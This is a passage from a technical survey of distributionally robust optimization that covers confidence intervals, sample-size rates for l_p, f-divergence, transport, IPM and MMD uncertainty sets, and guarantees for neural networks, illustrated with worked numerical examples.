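A reweighting set does not have to contain $P_0$ either, as long as some reweighting of the sample in it gives the model the same expected loss as $P_0$. Duchi and colleagues base their confidence intervals on this idea, which comes from the statistical method of empirical likelihood.

For a fixed model and an l_2 ball of likelihood ratios with small radius $\rho$, the robust loss is the sample mean of the loss plus $\rho$ times its standard deviation. By the central limit theorem, setting $\rho = 1.645/\sqrt n$ makes the robust loss an upper bound on the true mean about 95% of the time, whatever the dimension of the inputs. For 10,000 examples with a mean loss of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 0.308.

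The intervals of Duchi and colleagues are for the best achievable expected loss, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$, not the expected loss of a fixed model. If the best parameters are unique, the coverage probability becomes exact as $n$ grows. The upper end of the interval is the smallest robust loss over all parameters. The lower end is computed the same way, but with the best case in the uncertainty set instead of the worst.

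If training a network stops at a poor local minimum, the robust loss there is above the smallest possible value, so it is still a valid upper bound on the best achievable loss. The same failure makes the lower end of the interval too high, so that end is no longer valid. Neither end bounds the expected loss of the network that training returned.

That requires a finite-sample bound that holds for all parameters. Kuhn and colleagues outline one for chi-squared balls, from a separate 2019 paper by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong. The proof first bounds each fixed model's true loss by its sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A covering argument extends this bound to all models, and the chi-squared ball then replaces the standard deviation. The radius of the likelihood ratios again shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

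The confidence intervals, like the standard deviation formula behind them, do not apply directly to l_p balls around a ratio of one when $p \ne 2$, but one can still use them when $1 \le p < 2$. The $L^p(P)$ norm of a fixed function never decreases as $p$ rises, so for these exponents the l_p ball contains the l_2 ball with the same $\rho$, and its robust loss is a valid but more conservative upper bound. For $p > 2$ the inclusion reverses and this argument fails.

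### A fixed radius and the problem of rare losses

When the radius stays fixed to protect against distribution shift, the task is to estimate $R(\theta; P_0)$ itself. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for losses between 0 and $M$ and the ball $\|L\|_{L^p(P)} \le c$, the sampling error is at most of order

$$n^{-1/\max(p^*,\,2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for $p \ge 2$, as for an ordinary average, but $n^{-1/3}$ at $p = 1.5$ and $n^{-1/11}$ at $p = 1.1$.

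The rate is slower for small exponents because a very rare event can make up a large part of the worst case. Suppose the loss is $M$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise. Raising the probability of the high loss from $q$ to $w$ adds $w^p q^{1-p}$ to $\mathbb{E}_P[L^p]$, which cannot exceed $c^p$, so

$$w \le c\,q^{1/p^*}.$$

With $c = 2$, the worst case can raise the probability of an event from 0.0001 to 0.0002 at $p = \infty$, to 0.017 at $p = 2$ and to 0.072 at $p = 1.5$. A sample of 10,000 examples misses the event about 37% of the time. If the loss is $M$ on the event and zero elsewhere, the robust loss on such a sample is zero, but the true robust loss at $p = 1.5$ is $0.072M$. An event of probability $q = 1/n$ gives an error of order $n^{-1/p^*}$, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate.

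These rates describe how the error falls as the sample grows, but the constants in the upper bounds are loose. For example, testing a network on 10,000 fresh examples requires no uniform bound, yet with losses between 0 and 1, $p = 2$, $c = \sqrt2$ and 95% confidence, the explicit bound on the error is still about 3.5.

*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) extends the analysis for a single model to general f-divergences. The required sample size depends on how fast the function $f$ grows. If $f(t)/t$ increases without limit, some finite sample size is enough for every nominal distribution. For the Cressie–Read family with a fixed radius, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\max(2,\,p^*)}$ examples, with matching upper and lower bounds. The function $|t-1|^p$ grows at the same rate as the Cressie–Read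 function of order $p$, so the sample size for l_p balls around a ratio of one has the same exponent when $p > 1$.

At $p = 1$ the function grows only linearly, and no sample size works for every distribution. The worst-case distribution in an $l_1$ ball of radius 0.2 moves a probability of 0.1 to the highest loss, however rare that loss is. If the loss is 1 with probability $1/(2n)$ and zero otherwise, the robust loss is at least 0.1. But more than half of all samples of size $n$ contain no high loss, so the robust loss estimated from them is zero. Li proves that every other estimator also fails on some distribution.

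The full total variation set avoids this difficulty but is impractical for neural networks. Its worst case uses the highest possible loss rather than the highest loss with positive probability, so the estimate does not depend on seeing a rare example.

### Which subgroups the set protects

A fixed radius is easier to interpret in terms of subgroups. Take a subgroup that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Its distribution has a likelihood ratio of $1/\alpha$ inside the group and zero outside, so

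$$\|L\|_{L^p(P)} = \big(\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-p}\big)^{1/p} = \alpha^{-1/p^*}.$$

This is at most $c$ exactly when $\alpha \ge c^{-p^*}$. The ball therefore contains every subgroup with at least this share, and the population robust loss bounds each subgroup's expected loss.

The groups don't need sharp boundaries. If $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$ for some remainder $Q'$, the ratio for $Q$ never exceeds $1/\alpha$. Since $L$ has mean one,

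$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^p] \le \alpha^{-(p-1)}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L] = \alpha^{-(p-1)},$$

which leads to the same threshold. The result covers people with a particular undiagnosed condition, for instance, even if nothing in the data identifies them with certainty.

With $c = 2$, the thresholds and rates are as follows.

| $p$ | $p^*$ | Smallest share that the ball always includes | Rate of the sampling error | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
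|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1/2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1/8 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |

Smaller exponents protect smaller groups in the table only because $c$ is the same in every row. To protect all groups with a share of at least 1/8, one can also use $p = \infty$ with $c = 8$, which is CVaR. Every other ball that protects these groups contains the CVaR set, because all ratios in that set are at most $1/\alpha$. CVaR therefore gives the smallest robust loss among these balls, and it keeps the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. Smaller exponents are useful for protecting against distributions that make some even rarer examples much more common.

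For the balls around a ratio of one, the threshold is $1 - \rho/2$ at $p = 1$, $1/(1+\rho^2)$ at $p = 2$ and, if $\rho \ge 1$, $1/(1+\rho)$ at $p = \infty$. The smallest balls that contained the shift in the hospital example had radii of 0.8, 1.33 and 4, so they protect all groups with shares of at least 60%, 36% and 20% respectively. An l_1 ball needs a radius of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, to protect every group with a share of 10%.

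Protecting smaller groups takes more data. Write $\alpha = c^{-p^*}$ for the smallest protected share. The lower bound of Duchi and Namkoong then contains terms of order

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\alpha n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{M}{(\alpha n)^{1/p^*}},$$

if one ignores constants that depend on $p$ and $c$. Both depend on $\alpha n$, the expected number of examples in a group of that size. Halving the protected share therefore takes about twice as much data for the same error. With 10,000 examples, a group with a share of 1% has only about 100.

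Larger groups may also have a higher loss under the robust estimate. Duchi and Namkoong study estimating a single mean for a population of several groups, each normally distributed around its own centre. As the CVaR level falls to zero, the robust estimate, which uses no group labels, moves from the overall mean to the point that minimises the largest distance to any centre. Suppose 90% of people are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, both with variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The overall mean is 1, where the expected loss is 1 for the majority and 41 for the minority. The limiting robust estimate is 5, where the expected loss is 13 for both groups, so the average over everyone rises from 5 to 13.

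The bound for a given group can also be loose, because the ball contains every group of that size, including one made up of the hardest examples. If a quarter of all images come from one hospital and include the usual mix of easy and hard cases, their average loss may be far below the robust loss.

### Recent bounds for neural networks

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, look for bounds that avoid the covering argument of Duchi and Namkoong. (They are not the Zhou and Liu who developed the projection algorithm described earlier.) The covering argument counts how many models one needs so that every other model has nearly the same loss as one of them on all inputs. It fails even for classifiers that label the points of an interval as positive and all other points as negative. Classifiers for two different intervals give opposite labels to at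 least one point, so no finite list of models is enough.

Rademacher complexity instead measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match random plus and minus signs on the training examples. Zhou and Liu use it to bound the excess risk for Cressie–Read balls by a term of order $n^{-1/(2p^*)}$. The rate is $n^{-1/4}$ at $p = 2$ and $n^{-1/6}$ at $p = 1.5$, slower than Duchi and Namkoong's rates.

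One of Zhou and Liu's examples is a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and limits on the size of its weights. The bound grows with the input dimension and the number of hidden units. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and every size limit set to one, it contains a factor of about 84,000. Dividing by the square root of the number of training examples, here 60,000, reduces this only to about 340. The final bound is well above any loss such a network can have. The new method also helps little here, because they bound the network's complexity through the same kind of covering numbers. Their experiments use linear classifiers.

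For transport sets with a fixed radius, Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, cover the costs that adversarial training uses. These include a strict limit on each input and a softer version in which moves up to a set distance are free and longer ones carry a penalty. The loss must have a bounded slope in the input, but it need not be smooth, or convex in the parameters. For losses between 0 and 1, the smallest robust loss on the sample exceeds its population value by $2D_n + \varepsilon$ or more with probability at most

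$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the same bound holds in the other direction. With 60,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this probability is about 0.000006. The difficult part is $D_n$, which measures the complexity of the class of networks and shrinks as the sample grows. A further theorem shows that parameters which minimise the robust loss on the sample nearly minimise it on the population. As before, this applies to a global minimum and not to an arbitrary stationary point.

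Birrell and Shen also prove bounds for sets that combine reweighting with transport in classification problems. The distance from $P$ to $Q$ is then the smallest total cost of first reweighting $P$ and then moving the inputs to obtain $Q$. For a radius $\tau$, the robust loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0,\;\eta}\Big\{\lambda\tau + \eta + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\phi_\lambda - \eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

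where $\phi_\lambda$ is the loss at the worst perturbed input when $\lambda$ is the price of moving it. Training therefore perturbs each input and then gives more weight to the perturbed examples with the highest losses. A set of this kind can contain the shift that occurs when the small hospital both supplies more images and buys a new scanner. Neither a reweighting set nor a transport set with fixed labels handles that combination well.

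All these bounds compare a network with the best one in its class, and the best one may still be poor. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, include this approximation error. They estimate an unknown smooth function with networks whose weights have limited size, and allow the class of networks to grow with the sample. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess robust loss falls at the rate

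$$n^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the smoothness of the target and on the network. For every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P_0$, the excess expected loss is then at most a constant times the excess robust loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss function. The part with $\varepsilon$ remains however much data one collects.

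The input dimension also matters here because an arbitrary smooth function of many variables is hard to learn. With $\beta = 2$, halving the part of the error that depends on $n$ takes about 11 times as much data for ten inputs and more than $10^{59}$ times as much for 784 inputs. Liu and colleagues show that under certain conditions no method can improve on this rate for all such functions, so a useful guarantee for images would need stronger assumptions about the target than smoothness.

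## Comparison with sets defined by integral probability metrics

Every uncertainty set so far limits either how much the weights change or how far the inputs move. An integral probability metric (IPM) can describe sets of both kinds. It compares two distributions by their averages over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions and takes the largest difference:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big).$$

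The IPM set of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every $Q$ with $d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$. Several familiar distances differ only in the class.

| Distance | Test functions |
|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between −1/2 and 1/2 |
| Wasserstein distance of order 1 | Change by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs |
| Dudley metric | Largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1 |
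| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Norm at most 1 in the function space of a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are |

Kuhn and colleagues use this range for total variation. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) uses the range from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.

A larger function class provides more ways to distinguish two distributions, so the uncertainty set is smaller for a given radius. At any radius, the set contains only the nominal distribution if the class includes all bounded functions, and every distribution if the class includes only constants, since all distances are then zero.

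### Why every l_p ball of weights is an IPM ball

On a fixed sample, a test function is just a list $h$ of $n$ values. Because Hölder's inequality is tight,

$$\Big\|w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\Big\|_p = \max_{\|h\|_{p^*}\le 1}\; \sum_{i=1}^n h_i\Big(w_i-\frac1n\Big).$$

The l_p ball of weights is therefore the IPM ball whose test functions have an l_{p*} norm of at most 1. For the weight changes 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 from the background section, the best test vector is (1, −1, −1) at $p=1$, about (0.80, −0.27, −0.53) at $p=2$ and (1, 0, 0) at $p=\infty$. Their inner products with the weight changes are 0.6, 0.37 and 0.3, which are the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms of the changes.

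For likelihood ratios, the condition on the test functions becomes $\mathbb{E}_P|h|^{p^*}\le1$, or $|h|\le1$ on the training inputs when $p=1$. If $P$ is the empirical distribution, $h$ can be arbitrarily large away from the training inputs, so these balls exclude new inputs. The total variation class bounds test functions everywhere, so the full total variation set allows new inputs.

The l_2 ball of likelihood ratios is both a chi-squared ball and an IPM ball. This is consistent with the theorem of Sriperumbudur and colleagues that total variation is the only f-divergence that is also an IPM, apart from a trivial case. Their theorem requires a single class of test functions for all pairs of distributions, whereas the class for the l_2 ball depends on $P$. The IPM distance is also the square root of the chi-squared divergence, not the divergence itself.

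### Distance between inputs

Since l_p balls are also IPM balls, the main difference is whether the choice of test functions depends on the distance between inputs. Suppose three training inputs lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, each with weight 1/3, and we move a weight of 0.1 away from the input at 0.

| Test functions | Weight moves to the input at 1 | Weight moves to the input at 10 |
|---|---|---|
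| l_1 ball of weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lipschitz (Wasserstein, order 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Dudley | 0.067 | 0.167 |

Every other l_p norm also gives the two moves the same size. With the Lipschitz class, the longer move is ten times as large as the shorter one. The Dudley metric falls in between because its test functions are bounded, so no move of this weight can have a size above 0.2.

The Lipschitz, Dudley and kernel classes can also be used to estimate how far a population has shifted. Suppose the small hospital has samples of old and new images and wants to know what radius would have covered the change. Two samples of continuous data almost never share an input, so the total variation distance between them is 1 even if nothing has changed. For the Wasserstein distance, the Dudley metric and MMD, however, Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the distance between the samples converges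 to the distance between the populations as the samples grow. The first two can be computed by linear programming, and MMD has an explicit formula.

### Husain's identity

Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, proved a single formula for the robust loss of any IPM set. Let $\Theta(g)$ be the factor by which one has to enlarge the class before it contains $g$. For the Lipschitz class, $\Theta(g)$ is the steepest slope of $g$. For an l_p ball of weights, it is $\|g\|_{p^*}$. The robust loss is then

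$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \inf_{g_1+g_2=\ell}\Big\{\sup g_1-\mathbb{E}_P[g_1]+\varepsilon\,\Theta(g_2)\Big\}.$$

The formula splits the loss function into two parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and has a different term for each. The term for $g_1$ is the most that any distribution, inside the set or not, could raise the average of $g_1$, so it does not depend on the radius. The term for $g_2$ bounds how much a distribution inside the set could raise the average of $g_2$. Steep but small parts of the loss therefore belong in $g_1$, and gentle but large parts in $g_2$.

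Every split gives an upper bound, since the sum of the two terms is at least as large as any increase in the average of $\ell$. It is harder to prove that the best split makes this bound exact. Husain's proof assumes that the space of possible data is compact, as it is for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Husain illustrates the formula with the loss $\ell(t)=\sin 2t+t$, a normal distribution centred at zero and a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 1. The slope of this loss is $1+2\cos 2t$, which reaches 3, so charging for the whole loss by its slope gives a penalty of 3. Now put $\sin 2t$ in $g_1$ and $t$ in $g_2$. The sine has an average of 0 and a maximum of 1, so it costs 1. The function $t$ has slope 1, so it also costs 1. The exact penalty is therefore at most 2. (The real line is not compact, but the upper bound does not need that assumption.)

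If the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, the worst case reaches 2. It moves every input up to the next peak of the sine, an average distance of about 0.97, which raises the average loss by 1.97. It uses the remaining 0.03 of the budget to move a tiny share of the probability to a peak much further up. The Lipschitz bound gets worse as the radius grows, and at a radius of 10 it gives 30, compared with 11 for the split.

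### The centred penalty as a special case

Putting a constant $a$ in $g_1$ costs nothing, because its average is the same under every distribution. This gives Husain's simpler bound,

$$\text{robust loss}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\varepsilon\,\inf_a\Theta(\ell-a).$$

For an l_p ball of weights with radius $r$, the penalty is $r\min_a\|\ell-a\mathbf 1\|_{p^*}$, which Hölder's inequality gave earlier for weights that could be negative. The full identity also accounts for non-negativity. For losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 with $p=2$ and $r=0.6$, the simple bound gives a penalty of 2.245. The best split puts the values −0.80, 0, 0 and 0 in $g_1$, which adds 0.20 to the penalty. The remainder, 0.80, 1, 2 and 5, adds 2.015 after centring. The total penalty of 2.215 plus the mean loss of 2 gives the exact robust loss of 4.215 found earlier. The exact formula of Clavier and colleagues, which raises the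 lowest losses to a floor, is Husain's identity on a finite sample.

Husain also gives a condition for the uncentred penalty $\varepsilon\Theta(\ell)$ to be exact: $\ell$ must minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+\varepsilon\,\Theta(g)$$

over all functions $g$, for some distribution $\mu$. This is the objective of a regularised classifier that tries to tell $P$ from $\mu$. The condition is less exotic than it looks. Doubling $g$ doubles the objective, so its minimum can only be zero or minus infinity. A minimiser therefore exists only if $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\le\varepsilon\Theta(g)$ for every $g$, which puts $\mu$ inside the uncertainty set, and $\ell$ has to attain equality. In other words, the penalty is exact if some distribution in the set raises the expected loss by the full amount. That is hard to check for a network's loss, which nobody trained to be such a classifier.

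### Fisher and Sobolev IPMs

Two further classes lead to penalties that people already use for other reasons. *Fisher GAN* (2017) introduced the Fisher IPM for training generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the critic, cannot tell from real data. Its test functions satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]\le1$, where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of the two distributions. *Sobolev GAN* (2017) allows any reference distribution $\mu$. If $p$, $q$ and $m$ are the densities of $P$, $Q$ and $\mu$, the distance is

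$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{q-p}{m}\Big)^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Choosing $\mu=P$ turns this into $\big(\mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^2\big)^{1/2}$, so the Fisher ball is then the l_2 ball of likelihood ratios.

For a fixed $\mu$, Husain's simpler bound adds $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\ell)}$ to the mean loss. With $\mu=P$, this is again the standard deviation penalty. A broader $\mu$ lets the uncertainty set include inputs that are not in the training data. The formula is then usually only an upper bound, because attaining it would require reducing the probability of inputs with below-average losses, and the new inputs already have probability zero under $P$.

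The Sobolev IPM instead limits the slope of the test functions, requiring $\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla f\|^2\le1$. The penalty is $\varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla\ell\|^2\big)^{1/2}$, where the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square of the input gradient. This expression appeared earlier as an approximation for small Wasserstein balls of order 2, but here it is an upper bound at any radius.

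This result gives no useful guarantee for gradient penalties computed only at the training inputs. If $\mu$ is the empirical distribution, a test function can be flat near each training input and take arbitrary values in between. Every other distribution is then infinitely far from $\mu$, so the uncertainty set contains only the training distribution. The guarantee is useful only if $\mu$ also spreads over the region between the training inputs, and then the gradient has to be small there too.

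### What the identity offers a neural network

Husain's identity does not require the loss to be convex in either the parameters or the data. For a network, the main issue is computing the penalty. With an l_p ball of weights, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are vectors of length $n$, so the best split is easy to find however large the network is. With the Lipschitz class, they are functions on the whole input space, and even the Lipschitz constant of a given network is hard to compute, so in practice people use upper bounds.

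Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, give one for deep networks. Suppose the activation functions never increase distances and the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of change in the network's output. If labels stay fixed, the robust loss for a Wasserstein ball of order 1 is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon\,\Lambda\prod_{j}\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{op}},$$

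where $\|W_j\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $j$ can stretch a vector. The choice of l_p norm on the inputs affects how one measures the stretching in the first layer. Cranko and colleagues point out that a closely related penalty was already in use as spectral regularisation, with a coefficient that people chose by trial and error. The bound ties that coefficient to the radius.

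Like the layer-by-layer bounds discussed earlier, this product can be far too large, because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, if one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. The true slope is then 1, but the product of the norms is 4.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) kept an upper bound on the slope of a transformer language model throughout training. With 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. It needed a bound of $10^{264}$ to match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline. The true slope may be far smaller, but a penalty based on this bound would be enormous at any radius worth considering. Putting the whole loss in $g_1$ shows that the exact penalty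 never exceeds the highest possible loss minus the mean loss, and with a slope bound of $10^{264}$ this trivial limit is the only useful one.

GANs are an exception. Husain shows that if the real data distribution shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the GAN objective for a given generator rises by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\Theta(h)$ among the permitted critics $h$. If all the critics belong to the class of test functions, this factor is at most 1 and does not need to be computed. This holds even if the generator is highly nonconvex. In supervised learning, a network's loss does not normally belong to a standard class such as the Lipschitz functions with slope at most 1, but one can also choose the class to fit the losses.

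### Test functions taken from the decision problem

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, do this. Their test functions are the losses $\ell(\theta;\cdot)$ of all the permitted decisions $\theta$, and the uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\|Z\|^2\le\Omega.$$

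The constraint is one-sided because we only need to guard against distributions that raise the losses. The limit $\Omega$ on the second moment keeps the distributions well behaved.

The argument for this set is that ordinary distances between distributions can be large when the expected losses don't change and small when they do. Suppose the loss is $|\theta_1-z_1|+100\,|\theta_2-z_2|$. Two distributions with the same marginal distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same expected loss for every decision, even if the variables are independent in one and perfectly correlated in the other, but they can be far apart in Wasserstein distance. Moving all the probability from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01) changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01, but it raises the expected loss of the decision (0, 0) by 1.

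The set can change which model robust training picks, even though the constraint allows every model's loss to rise by the same $\varepsilon$, because one distribution has to satisfy the constraints for all models at once. In the hospital example, suppose only the hospitals' shares can change. Raising the small hospital's share by $\Delta$ raises the loss of model A by $1.9\Delta$ and that of model B by $0.2\Delta$. Model A's constraint therefore limits $\Delta$ to $\varepsilon/1.9$. The robust losses are $0.29+\varepsilon$ for A and about $0.42+0.105\,\varepsilon$ for B, so robust training picks B once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.145.

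The set contains the true distribution as long as the average losses on the sample are close to their true values for all decisions simultaneously. Fang and colleagues prove that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough with high probability. This rate does not depend on the dimension $d$ of the data, whereas a Wasserstein ball needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ to contain the true distribution.

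The radius still depends on the number of parameters. For light-tailed losses and $m$ parameters, it grows roughly like $\sqrt{m\log n/n}$. With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and all the constants in the formula set to one, the radius is about 0.04 for ten parameters and about 10 for a million, which is larger than most losses a network could have.

The same approach works for other kinds of data, as long as one can reliably estimate each decision's expected loss. When some of the data are corrupted, for example, Fang and colleagues divide the sample into blocks, average the loss in each and use the median of these averages. In a regression with 20% outliers and 50 input variables, this version had a lower error on clean test data than three Wasserstein methods, two of which were designed for outliers. In an inventory problem with three products, the targeted set had the lowest average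 cost under all four kinds of demand tested, with the clearest advantage when demand was heavy-tailed.

Computing the worst case is harder because the exact dual problem has a multiplier for every permitted decision, and so infinitely many unknowns. Fang and colleagues replace the full range of decisions with a random sample. Dropping the constraints for the other decisions can only enlarge the uncertainty set, so the robust loss remains an upper bound whenever the original set contains the true distribution.

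The sampled problem becomes a conic program, a convex problem that standard software can solve, if the loss is the maximum of a moderate number of affine functions of the data whose coefficients are affine in the decision. Inventory costs and absolute errors in linear regression have this form. The absolute error of a network of rectified linear units is also piecewise affine in the input. But its coefficients are products of weights from different layers, and the number of pieces can be enormous, so the tractable version does not cover deep networks.

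## Comparison with sets defined by maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one of the easiest IPMs to compute, because its best test function has an explicit formula. Unlike an l_p ball of weights, it also depends on how similar the examples are. For neural networks, however, an MMD set falls well short of combining the simple computation of an l_2 ball with the wider reach of a transport set, although these two properties suggest that it might.

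### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel $k(z, z')$ measures the similarity of two examples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z,z') = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|z-z'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the scale. Two examples at a distance of $0.46\sigma$ have a similarity of 0.9, and two at a distance of $3\sigma$ have a similarity of 0.01.

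The kernel's function space $\mathcal{H}$ contains all weighted sums $f = \sum_i a_i k(z_i, \cdot)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j)$. The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the function

$$\mu_P(z) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}[k(Z, z)],$$

the average similarity between $z$ and a random draw from $P$. For every $f$ in $\mathcal H$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}_P[f]$ equals the inner product of $f$ and $\mu_P$. The largest difference in expectation over test functions of norm at most 1 is therefore $\|\mu_Q - \mu_P\|_{\mathcal H}$, and this is the MMD. Its square involves only average similarities:

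$$\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Y)],$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$.

The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $k(z,z') = zz'$ for numbers, which compares only means. All normal distributions centred at zero are at distance zero from each other under this kernel, so a set that contains one contains them all. The kernel $(1+zz')^2$ compares the first two moments. With this kernel and a radius of zero, the uncertainty set contains every distribution with the nominal mean and variance, as in Scarf's inventory problem. The Gaussian kernel distinguishes all distributions. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so the MMD never exceeds $\sqrt2$ and a set of that radius contains every distribution.

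### An l_2 ball reshaped by similarity

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, study both the full MMD set and a restricted version that keeps all probability on the training examples. In the restricted set, a distribution is again a list of weights $w$. With $v = w - \tfrac1n\mathbf 1$, its mean embedding differs from the nominal one by $\sum_i v_i k(z_i,\cdot)$, so its distance from the nominal distribution is

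$$\sqrt{\Big(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\Big)^{\!\top} K \Big(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\Big)}, \qquad K_{ij} = k(z_i,z_j).$$

If $K$ is the identity matrix, the maximum mean discrepancy is the l_2 distance between the weights. The kernel matrix of a Gaussian kernel approaches the identity as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. Any other kernel matrix stretches the l_2 ball in some directions and squeezes it in others.

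As long as no weight reaches zero, the robust loss has a formula like the one for the l_2 ball:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i + \varepsilon\,\min_a\sqrt{(\ell-a\mathbf 1)^\top K^{-1}(\ell-a\mathbf 1)}.$$

Take the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 again, with a radius of 0.1. Suppose the first two examples have a similarity of 0.9, as do the last two, and examples from different pairs have a similarity of 0:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

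Moving a weight of $\delta$ between two examples with similarity $\kappa$ changes the distribution by $\delta\sqrt{2-2\kappa}$ in maximum mean discrepancy. This distance is $0.45\delta$ within a pair and $1.41\delta$ between pairs, whereas in the l_2 norm it is $1.41\delta$ for any two examples.

| Set | Robust loss | Weights on the losses 0, 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 ball | 2.37 | 0.197, 0.223, 0.250, 0.330 |
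| Restricted MMD set | 2.74 | 0.172, 0.307, 0.058, 0.463 |

The example with loss 2 keeps its weight in the l_2 ball but loses most of it in the MMD set, because moving weight to its neighbour with loss 5 adds little to the MMD. The example with loss 1 gains weight even though its loss is below average, because weight moves to it from its neighbour with loss 0.

The MMD set is larger than the l_2 ball in some directions and smaller in others. Shifting weight from one pair to the other uses more of the radius than it does in the l_2 ball. For losses of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the penalty is therefore 0.145, compared with 0.200 for the l_2 ball. The kernel makes training penalise differences in loss between similar examples more heavily, and differences between clusters less.

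That is a disadvantage when the proportions of the clusters change. In the hospital example, suppose that two images have a similarity of 0.9 if they come from the same hospital and 0 otherwise. The shift that raised the small hospital's share from 10% to 50% then has an MMD of 0.54 from the original distribution. Putting all the weight on a single image from the large hospital gives an MMD of only 0.34, so an MMD set that contains the shift also contains this distribution. The smallest l_2 ball that contains the shift limits any single image to a weight of 0.14.

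Zhu and colleagues define a kernel version of CVaR that offers a remedy. By duality, its uncertainty set on the training examples contains the weights in the MMD ball whose likelihood ratios are at most $1/\alpha$. A limit of 5 on the ratio would cap the weight of each of the 100 images at 0.05.

The kernel also makes little difference if all examples are about equally similar. When every pair of examples has similarity $b$, the MMD set is an l_2 ball of radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-b}$, a case that Staib and Jegelka link to variance regularisation. Distances between random points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, so an MMD set with a kernel on raw pixels may differ little from an l_2 ball.

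A kernel that compares images but ignores their labels causes a different problem. Two copies of one image with different labels then have similarity 1, so moving weight between them does not change the maximum mean discrepancy. If both pairs in the four-example calculation had similarity 1, the robust loss would be 3 even at radius zero, because each pair's weight could all move to the example with the higher loss.

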